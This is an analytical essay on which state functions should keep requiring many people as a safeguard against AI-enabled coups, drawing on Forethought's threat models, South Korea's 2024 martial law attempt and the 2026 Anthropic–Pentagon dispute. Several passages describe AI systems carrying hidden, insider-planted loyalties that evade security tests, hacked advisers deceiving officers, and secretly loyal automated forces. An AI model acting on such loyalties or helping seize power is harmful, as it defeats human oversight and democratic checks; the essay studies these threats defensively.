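# Which Functions Should Keep Needing Many People: Human Involvement as a Safeguard Against AI-Enabled Power Grabs

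## Why seizing power has needed many people, and how to compare the places to keep them

A power grab means taking or keeping control of a state by illegitimate means. It can be a sudden coup, in which officers or politicians use or threaten force, or backsliding, in which an elected leader dismantles the limits on the office step by step. Nobody can do either alone. Soldiers have to hold the roads, officials have to carry out the decrees, technicians have to keep the networks running, and election staff have to report the count the leader wants. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In 2025 several groups of researchers argued that AI could take over much of this work, which would remove the people who could refuse. This raises the question of which kinds of work should keep requiring many people, even where machines would do it faster or more cheaply.

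### The cooperation check

Rulers need the help of many people who can refuse, and this limit on their power can be called the cooperation check. Even dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert a leader who displeases them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) takes this point from *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors.

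Rulers depend on subordinates to carry out their orders, which gives subordinates a power that no law has to grant. An order to arrest the legislature works only if a lieutenant passes it on and a squad carries it out. Rulers know this, so it restrains them even before they give an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a government cannot antagonise its police, intelligence services and army too far, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. If AI systems can make the arrest, soldiers can't stop it by refusing, and the ruler no longer has to worry beforehand about whether they will refuse.

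Needing many people has often failed to prevent coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), the main statement of the argument, cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. So plotters have needed many people, but never most people. A soldier deciding whether to join a coup looks largely at what other soldiers seem likely to do, so political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on everyone else's. The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* draws on that literature to explain why coups are rare in democracies. Democracies rely on shared beliefs about who is legitimate, on professional norms, and on having several places where someone can block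 a decision. All of these safeguards depend on the plotter needing many people to cooperate.

### What the AI would have to be able to do

Forethought, a research organisation, says its argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when its report came out. It assumes systems that outperform top human experts, for the same amount of computation, in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system if each copy used computation about as efficiently as a human brain does.

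The argument does not depend on all of these large assumptions holding at once. Replacing a clerk is much easier than replacing an infantry platoon, and Forethought argues that loyal AI in government offices could widen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents even if no army had deployed any robots. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively against political enemies. Automating part of an army could also be enough to seize power, for the same reason that a few battalions have been enough.

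The report describes three ways AI could then serve a plotter. Institutional leaders could have systems built to obey them personally. Someone inside an AI company could give a system a hidden loyalty that security tests miss and that affects its behavior only later. Or a few executives or officials could have AI capabilities that nobody else has. Personal obedience bears most directly on the cooperation check. In Forethought's example, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a period of tension with a rival. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

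None of this is certain. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists developments that would push the other way, including strong commercial competition that keeps good models in many hands and tools that make governments more transparent. The profile also gives examples of how many workers large undertakings have needed, which AI could change. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate, and the leaders of undertakings that size have had to persuade their workers that the work was at least acceptable.

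### Keeping people necessary, or building AI that refuses

One response is to keep humans necessary by rule. A law might require that only human soldiers police domestic protests, or that an official sign every decision to strike a voter from the register. The LessWrong post calls this keeping humans "load-bearing" in the institutions that matter most. Its strength is that nobody has to trust an AI system. A conscript has no hidden loyalty planted by the developer of an earlier product, and a thousand conscripts make something like a thousand separate decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for disobedience as human control did.

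The weakness of such rules is that they are a burden every day but help only in a rare emergency. The same paper predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper systems, free from human limitations, should replace human operators, and that refusing to adopt them will look irresponsible. It suggests an unusual way out, in which each country could insist in arms control talks that its adversaries keep humans in command.

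The other response is to make the AI itself refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a 2026 document setting out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, describes the cooperation check in much the same terms as Forethought does. It asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The document absolutely prohibits Claude from helping with the most flagrant attempts to seize control. In milder cases, it asks Claude to judge whether the process is fair, whether the power stays answerable to courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

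A model that refuses illegitimate orders can still do legitimate work at full speed, so this safeguard doesn't require giving up the benefits of automation. It also applies wherever the model is used.

A million copies of one model are a weaker safeguard than a million people because the copies share their training. A forged court order that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others too. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's errors can repeat across conversations and that Claude cannot always verify what people tell it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also covers only the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. A government that wants an obedient system can look for a developer who will train one. It is also open to dispute whether current models could act as a safeguard at all. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*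 (2025) observes that armies expect human subordinates to question or override unlawful orders, and doubts that the AI of early 2025 could be a good subordinate in that sense.

The two responses can work together, and both Forethought and the LessWrong post recommend some of each, for instance training systems to follow the law while also splitting command of autonomous weapons among several officers. Unlike refusal training, rules that keep people necessary require someone to choose where each one applies.

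### Five functions and three tests

The work on which a power grab depends falls roughly into five functions:

- **Coercion** is the use or threat of force. A soldier refuses to fire on a crowd.
- **Administration** is the carrying out of state decisions, elections included. An election official will not certify a count that she knows to be false.
- **Surveillance** is finding out what people do, say and plan. An analyst leaves a dissident's name out of a report.
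- **Communications** covers the channels through which people get news and organise. A network engineer ignores an order to cut off mobile internet.
- **Compute** means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. An employee who holds one of the required approvals withholds it from a training run that nobody will explain.

Compute differs from the other four functions because people plotting to seize power in the twentieth century did not need data centres. It belongs on the list because the machines that would replace soldiers, clerks and analysts depend on it. Requiring human involvement in the control of compute could in principle affect the other four functions at once, which is why multi-party permissions inside AI companies have attracted interest.

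Three criteria help compare these functions. **Leverage** is how much harder a power grab becomes when a function requires many people. **Efficiency loss** is the money, speed, accuracy or security that a society gives up by keeping people in a function that AI could perform. Keeping people can reduce security because each additional person with access could leak information, take a bribe or make a mistake. **Erosion** is the weakening, evasion or repeal of the requirement to involve many people under competitive, fiscal, security or political pressure.

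Scoring these separately and adding them up would be a mistake, because higher cost makes erosion more likely and erosion reduces leverage. Forethought warns that overcautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make them harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. By contrast, a leader would struggle to justify removing a safeguard that slows nobody down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a burdensome rule would stop eight in ten attempts while in force, but has only a one-in-four chance of still being in force when an attempt comes. Overall, it stops two in ten. A less burdensome rule that would stop only four in ten, but has a three-in-four chance of surviving, stops three in ten.

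Even this overstates the value of the costly rule, because plotters choose when to act, and a sensible one would first get the rule removed by citing its expense. Hadshar concedes that people in authority might simply remove safeguards that become inconvenient, and this may be the most serious objection to the whole approach. Forethought has a partial answer. A government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service under which it buys AI, and other powerful actors will defend arrangements that protect them. Laws are hard to pass but also hard to repeal, while a company can quickly adopt or drop an internal policy. Forethought adds that many would-be plotters are probably opportunists, who act only if they get an easy chance. A safeguard that a determined president could dismantle in a year may still stop someone unwilling to spend that long.

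### Headcount and veto

Leverage also depends on what the people in a function can do. *Headcount* is the number of people a procedure formally involves. A *veto* is their practical ability to stop the action, which requires information, time, authority and protection from punishment. Suppose twelve officials must approve each mass detention order. If they see the evidence, have a day to read it and keep their jobs after voting no, any of the twelve can realistically refuse. If they see only a one-line summary and a button, and a supervisor counts their rejections, the headcount is still twelve but almost none of them can realistically refuse. Critics have accused Israel of this kind of rubber-stamp review in its use of the Lavender targeting system.

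Information is the easiest of the four to overlook. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army's soldiers are still largely human, but its officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers have not been replaced and still have the authority to refuse, but they no longer know that refusing would have worked. In a coordination game, refusal depends mostly on that knowledge.

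### Substitution between functions

A plotter may not need the function that a society has protected. Suppose a president wants to stop an opposition-led parliament from meeting. In the past he would have needed force, information and administration: say 300 soldiers to close the building, 40 analysts to find out where the members planned to gather instead, and 60 officials to cancel their passes and freeze their accounts. AI can now do the work of the analysts and officials, but a law requires the soldiers to be human.

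If the plan needs all three, that law is enough, because the soldiers can refuse and parliament then meets. But suppose the administrative systems can void the members' mandates and block their money, and monitoring software finds each new meeting place early enough for its owner to receive a closure notice. Then parliament does not meet, and no soldier gets an order. The law has kept 300 people in the coercion function but gives no protection against this plan.

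More generally, for each route to the goal, count the people who would have to agree. The plotter will take the route with the lowest count, so a human requirement adds leverage only if it raises that minimum. In the example the counts are 300 by force and zero by administration, and raising the number of soldiers to 3,000 leaves the minimum at zero. Requiring the 60 officials as well, with a real veto, lifts it to 60. (A count is of course crude: ten judges with secure tenure may be harder to move than a thousand frightened conscripts.)

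Substitution can also happen inside a function. Forethought points out that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended use, so a limit on military robots gives little protection if someone can quickly repurpose a large fleet of general-purpose ones. A rule about the national army also doesn't cover a company that builds its own weapons in secret, which the report treats as a separate path to a coup.

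Protecting some of the five functions can still help even if the others are left unprotected. The LessWrong post borrows from the sociologist Michael Mann the idea that ideological, economic, military and political power can be converted into one another, but notes that they often convert surprisingly poorly. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to get rich or famous. Something similar probably holds for the five functions. Soldiers can shut a parliament within an hour, but frozen accounts take days to hurt people, which gives judges, journalists and foreign governments time to react. A rule that leaves only slow routes open therefore helps, even though those routes involve no people.

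## What coup plotters had to control: South Korea in 2024 and earlier attempts

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to seize power quickly by sending soldiers to stop the National Assembly from voting. The Assembly's opposition majority had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. The attempt collapsed within six hours. Courts have since examined each order, and their findings show which people a present-day plotter needed, which of them held back, and whose presence made no difference.

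### The night of 3–4 December 2024

A South Korean president may declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but must lift it if more than half of the Assembly's 300 members vote to end it. Yoon's opponents had enough votes, so his plan depended on keeping them out of the chamber.

Yoon had been preparing for months. According to later accounts, he told a dinner party in March 2024 that he would soon declare martial law, and his defence minister objected. In September Yoon moved that minister to another job and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, an old school friend who favoured the plan.

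The law also required the Cabinet to deliberate first. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reported for the Associated Press that Yoon called 11 ministers to his office shortly before going on television, and called nine others too late or not at all. Several of the 11 testified that he simply informed them of his decision. The meeting lasted about five minutes.

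Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. A decree that took effect at 23:00 banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, put the media under military control and allowed arrests without a warrant. Police had closed the Assembly's gates by 23:04. The Army Special Warfare Command sent its 707th Special Mission Group and a special forces brigade to the building, and the Capital Defense Command also sent troops.

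Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission, because Yoon claimed that fraud had decided that year's parliamentary election. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an English translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, describes them taking the phones of on-duty staff and recording the computer systems. About 1,600 troops took part in all.

The 707th was to arrive by helicopter, which meant crossing restricted airspace over the capital. The Capital Defense Command first received a request for clearance at 22:48 and turned it down several times, because nobody would give the purpose of the flights. It granted clearance at 23:31, and the helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:50.

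By then the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, had livestreamed his drive to the Assembly to some 70,000 viewers and asked citizens to come. He and the Speaker had both climbed over a fence to get in. Crowds gathered outside and blocked military vehicles, while parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors. When soldiers broke windows and entered, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers.

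Between 00:40 and 00:50 Yoon ordered his commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* reports that, according to the indictment, he also said troops could shoot if they had to. The session opened at 00:48. At 01:02 all 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave nine minutes later, and the Cabinet formally ended martial law at 04:30.

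### Whose refusal mattered

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The finding strongly supports the cooperation check, but it covers people who did very different things.

Relative to their number, the airspace officers may have mattered most. They delayed the operation by 43 minutes. If they had cleared the first request and the helicopters had still taken 19 minutes to arrive, the 707th would have reached the Assembly at about 23:07, when many members were still on their way. The officers did not need to recognise a coup to do this, because they were following an ordinary procedure that denies clearance to flights without a stated purpose.

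At the doors of the chamber, the outcome depended on field commanders and their soldiers. Their superiors had told many of them that the emergency concerned North Korea, and most learned their destination only on the way. This got them to the building, but it stopped working once they could see that they were facing parliamentary aides with fire extinguishers.

It is harder to know how much credit their generals deserve. Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Special Warfare Command, told legislators three days later that he had judged the order to drag members out illegal, withheld live ammunition from individual soldiers and told his troops not to enter the chamber. In September 2026 a Seoul court found that he had nonetheless taken the leading part in sending special forces to stop the vote. According to 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, in iNews24, the court gave Kwak credit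 for his consistent testimony. When the Capital Defense commander pointed to the absence of violence, the court attributed it largely to passive field commanders and soldiers and to resisting citizens. Everyone involved in a failed coup has a reason to claim they refused orders, so the court's version deserves more weight than the generals' own.

Refusals to help with surveillance are well documented, but their effect is uncertain. The plotters had a list of 14 people to find, including the Speaker and party leaders. Yoon phoned Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to help. Hong refused, and Yoon dismissed him. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he had also ignored a request to track politicians because it was illegal. The arrest teams detained nobody, but several of their targets were in the Assembly on live video, so it is unclear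 whether the lack of location data prevented their arrest.

Cho's case also shows that one person can refuse in one function and comply in another. His officers sealed the Assembly. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026), the court that convicted him pointed out that the police had let soldiers in while keeping legislators out.

Some troops sent to an election commission training centre drove slowly, stopped at rest areas and ate instant noodles at a convenience store. Another unit still reached the server room at the commission's headquarters. The stalling is good evidence that soldiers doubted their orders, but it probably didn't change the outcome, because the vote in Seoul had already ended the operation.

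The interior minister also asked the head of the fire service to help the police cut power and water to news organisations critical of the government. Officials passed the request down the chain of command, but nobody acted on it.

Eleven members were present at the Cabinet meeting, and most of the Cabinet reportedly opposed the declaration, but nobody had a veto. In November 2026 the Supreme Court held, in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo, that the meeting could not have constrained Yoon and was little more than a formality. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* also describes the dissent of three justices, who argued that Han foresaw that the meeting would serve as a pretext and still did nothing except secure a quorum.

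The constitution also required the prime minister and the relevant ministers to countersign the declaration. They did not, but Yoon announced it anyway. A missing signature stops an action only if the next person in the chain asks to see it. The Cabinet's procedure failed because the commanders never asked for a countersigned proclamation. The airspace procedure worked because officers asked what the flights were for.

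### What the courts have decided

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. In a final judgment in July, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's separate seven-year sentence for bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reported that five senior commanders received terms of nine to 18 years in September.

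In October a court acquitted two former generals whom prosecutors had accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026).

The latest major judgment came on 19 November 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled for the first time on martial law itself, finding it unconstitutional and illegal. It sent Han's 15-year sentence back to the appeals court because prosecutors had not proved what he intended before the declaration. According to News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026), it upheld other findings against him, including that he had examined the plans to cut electricity and water to news organisations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* counts 56 people facing insurrection charges. The appeals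 court will rule on Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and the two police chiefs on 26 January 2027.

These rulings raise the personal risk of obeying orders in a future coup attempt. The February judgment held that people who had not known of the plan beforehand could still be guilty if they recognised its purpose while taking part in the violence. In August a court applied this kind of responsibility well below the top of the chain of command. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) describes the case of the 707th's commander, whose men broke the windows and cut the building's power. If the rulings survive appeal, the threat of prison will give a colonel who receives such an order a personal reason to hesitate, which a machine would not have.

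### Luttwak's list

In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak wrote that coup plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. He thought this was possible because a modern bureaucracy responds to orders from the top almost mechanically, so plotters who take the top also gain control of the officials below.

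Coup plotters first have to neutralise the police, the security services and any army units close enough to fight back in time. To neutralise a unit, they only need to win over a few officers and technicians without whom it can't move or communicate.

Then come the physical targets:

- the main broadcasting station, with rival stations put out of action
- telephone exchanges and other telecommunications
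- the roads into the capital and its main junctions
- airports and other transport facilities
- the public buildings that people associate with power

Plotters also have to arrest the leaders who could organise resistance, and deal with parties, trade unions and religious bodies, which can bring people onto the streets.

Yoon did badly on this list. As president he already commanded the army, which is more than most plotters ever control. But he seized no broadcasters and left the mobile networks running, though other governments have ordered telecom staff to switch them off. His men arrested no one, and his police guarded the gates of the Assembly but neglected its fence.

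Most of Luttwak's targets fall under coercion and communications. Few involve ordinary administration, because he expected clerks to keep working for whoever was in charge. This complicates the placement of safeguards, because civil servants who obey automatically do not hinder a coup, however many there are. On Luttwak's account, their obedience is what makes the state worth seizing. They become an obstacle only when they have the means and the habit of checking where an order came from.

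### Why plotters go for the radio station

Luttwak explained what plotters should seize, while Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, asked why some coup attempts succeed and others fail with similar forces. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh collected data on about 470 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing participants in Ghana's many coups. He argued that a coup is mainly a coordination game, because soldiers dread fighting one another and want to be on the winning side. Older accounts treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

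As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at +1 (promotion) and joining a failed one at −3 (prison). Staying loyal is worth −1 if the coup succeeds, because the new rulers dismiss him, and 0 if it fails. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, joining is worth q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3, and loyalty is worth −q. He joins when q is above 0.6, whatever he thinks of the president. If breaking his oath troubles him enough to lower the value of joining by 1, the threshold rises to 0.8.

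Suppose every officer starts at q = 0.5. Nobody joins, and the coup fails. If a broadcast raises them all to 0.85, even the scrupulous ones join, and the coup succeeds. The same army with the same opinions can produce either result. A private message cannot do this, because the officer who receives it does not know what the others have heard, whereas he knows that everyone else is hearing a public broadcast too.

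Plotters' claims of support have to be believable. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, explains Singh's point that plotters do better to announce the backing of senior generals than the support of the entire nation. Seizing well-known buildings makes the announcement more credible, as does each hour that passes without a public denial.

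Singh's success rates by rank fit the theory. Attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two times in three, those led by middle-ranking officers about four times in ten, and those led by junior officers and enlisted men fewer than three times in ten. Generals can summon the other commanders and declare that everyone has agreed, and if no one objects, each commander assumes the others support the coup. Colonels can't call such a meeting, so they need a radio station to make the same claim.

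The figures alone do not settle the matter, because generals also command more troops and can pick a better moment. This is why Singh's case needs the interviews. The dataset also covers only attempted coups, so it leaves out plotters who stayed home because they expected others to refuse, even though these are the cases where the cooperation check worked best.

The night in Seoul fits Singh's account fairly well. At 22:30 the defence minister held a video conference with senior commanders and threatened to punish insubordination, which is the method generals use in Singh's account. Lee's livestream, the television pictures from the Assembly and the vote worked against him, because every officer could see them and knew that the others could too. The troops still had their weapons at 01:02, and they left more than three hours before Yoon conceded. However, the vote also had legal force, and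 soldiers who cared only about the law would have left at the same moment. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the troops left because of the law or because of what they expected other soldiers to do.

### Moscow in 1991 and Turkey in 2016

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 should have done well by Singh's rates, since they included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They isolated the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. But they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, and state television news that evening showed him denouncing them from the top of a tank. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament. On the night of 20 August, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm it and army commanders stalled. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day.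 The attempt failed because the plotters could not get a few hundred specialists to use force. Their failure to control communications helps to explain why those specialists had come to doubt that the plotters would win.

In Turkey, in July 2016, the plotters had men willing to shoot. By the military's own count, about 8,600 of its members took part, roughly 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. They took the chief of the general staff hostage, blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, bombed the parliament and forced a presenter on the state channel to read out their statement. But they had secured only one of the country's many broadcasters. Soon afterwards President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel, by video call on the presenter's phone, and told people to go into the streets. Commanders who had not joined went on television to say that the plotters were a small minority.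 By morning the soldiers on the bridge had surrendered, and around 250 people besides the plotters were dead. The attempt failed because the plotters did not control communications. Once the public and the rest of the army knew that most of the military had not joined, the plotters could not create the impression that they had already won.

### What this implies for placing safeguards

These cases suggest that keeping a large human army is not enough to prevent a coup, because plotters may need only a small part of it. South Korea has around half a million people in uniform, and Yoon's operation used about 1,600 troops, or roughly 0.3 per cent of them. In Libya in 1969, some 70 officers and enlisted men, most of them from the Signal Corps, overthrew the king. Davidson makes a similar argument about automated forces. If a tenth of such a force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other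 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough to carry out a coup.

Requiring human involvement therefore helps most in the units near the seat of government and the procedures they depend on, including the guard at parliament, the police at its gates and control of the airspace. A law that kept 300,000 infantry human but let software approve flights over the capital would have removed the people who delayed the helicopters in 2024. Requiring people to approve those flights while allowing the infantry to be automated would cost far less and might protect more. That safeguard would also have to work after a leader replaced the people in those posts, since Yoon removed an unwilling defence minister in about five months without automating anything.

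Slow takeovers normally use that method. Davidson observes that mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well, and he gives Hungary and Venezuela as examples. Neither government needed troops for the changes described here. Viktor Orbán's alliance won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. It enlarged the Constitutional Court, removed more than 200 judges by lowering their retirement age, created a new media regulator and replaced members of the election commission. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's majority expanded the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004, and in 2007 his government declined to renew the licence of a television channel that criticized it.

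A rule that soldiers must be human would not have affected any of this, and neither would a rule that judges and regulators must be human, because they already were. The leaders left the posts in place and replaced the people in them. In a slow takeover, protection therefore depends more on who appoints officials, how long they serve and who can dismiss them than on how many there are. Numbers matter more when the participants do not owe their positions to the leader, as with citizens who witness an election count.

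AI would still make a difference, because loyalists are limited in number and a leader who fills the offices with AI systems does not have to find any.

Earlier coups offer almost no guidance on compute, because the plotters had no use for data centres. Broadcasting stations are the nearest parallel, since they too occupy a small number of known buildings and are run by a few trained people. A plotter can use a captured station within minutes, but captured chips are of little use without the models, power supply and staff to operate them. A more likely plotter already has lawful control of the machines, as Yoon had lawful command of the army, and would not need to seize them.

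## Soldiers and autonomous weapons: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The soldiers' restraint in Seoul mattered because Yoon had no other way to get legislators out of the chamber. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, would give a plotter another way. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought publicly over whether the company could keep its AI model Claude out of such weapons. Anthropic also refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned Claude from its systems, and Anthropic sued.

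### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

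That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

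Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. A formal notice dated 3 March followed.

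A disagreement over Claude's use in a real operation had made the dispute worse. An Anthropic executive had commented on that use to a software vendor, and Michael took the comment as the company questioning a live mission. RedState reports that press accounts Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation, and the government does not dispute that he did.

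### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

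On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied section 3252. Much of her reasoning was that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the military has it, or see what military users type into it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also could not reconcile the supposed threat with what officials were doing at the time. Days before calling Anthropic dangerous, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to work for him, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing.

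The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive is irrelevant. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

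Henderson argued that "manipulate" should have a hostile sense because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction it dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of a software firm that can cut off customers who do not pay, which might count as a risk under the majority's reading.

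The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority thought it was enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but they conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that it retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term.

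On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not extend to the rest of the federal government.

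### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon has a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public does not choose Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system on which missions depend. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. If so, a unit in combat might have had to wait for the company's answer. On the constitutional question, the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court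 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The department also denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that view, the dispute was only about who decides how Claude may be used. But if the department wanted neither use, the clause would have restricted it little in practice, which weakens the claim that removing Claude was urgent.

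Anthropic replied that the law on surveillance is out of date. Amodei told Michael that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators did not anticipate, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. An agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records that it has never had the staff to read together, but a model could read them, so "all lawful uses" would permit more than it appears to.

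On the ban itself, Anthropic could point out that it had not tried to stop the Pentagon from leaving and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department may buy from whomever it likes. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former senior security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, argued that no company can keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

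In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to a system in which military officials and an AI company decide in private how much surveillance Americans will face. The foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court, but Guariglia wants Congress to legislate. This seems right, and it also answers the Pentagon, because elected officials would write the law.

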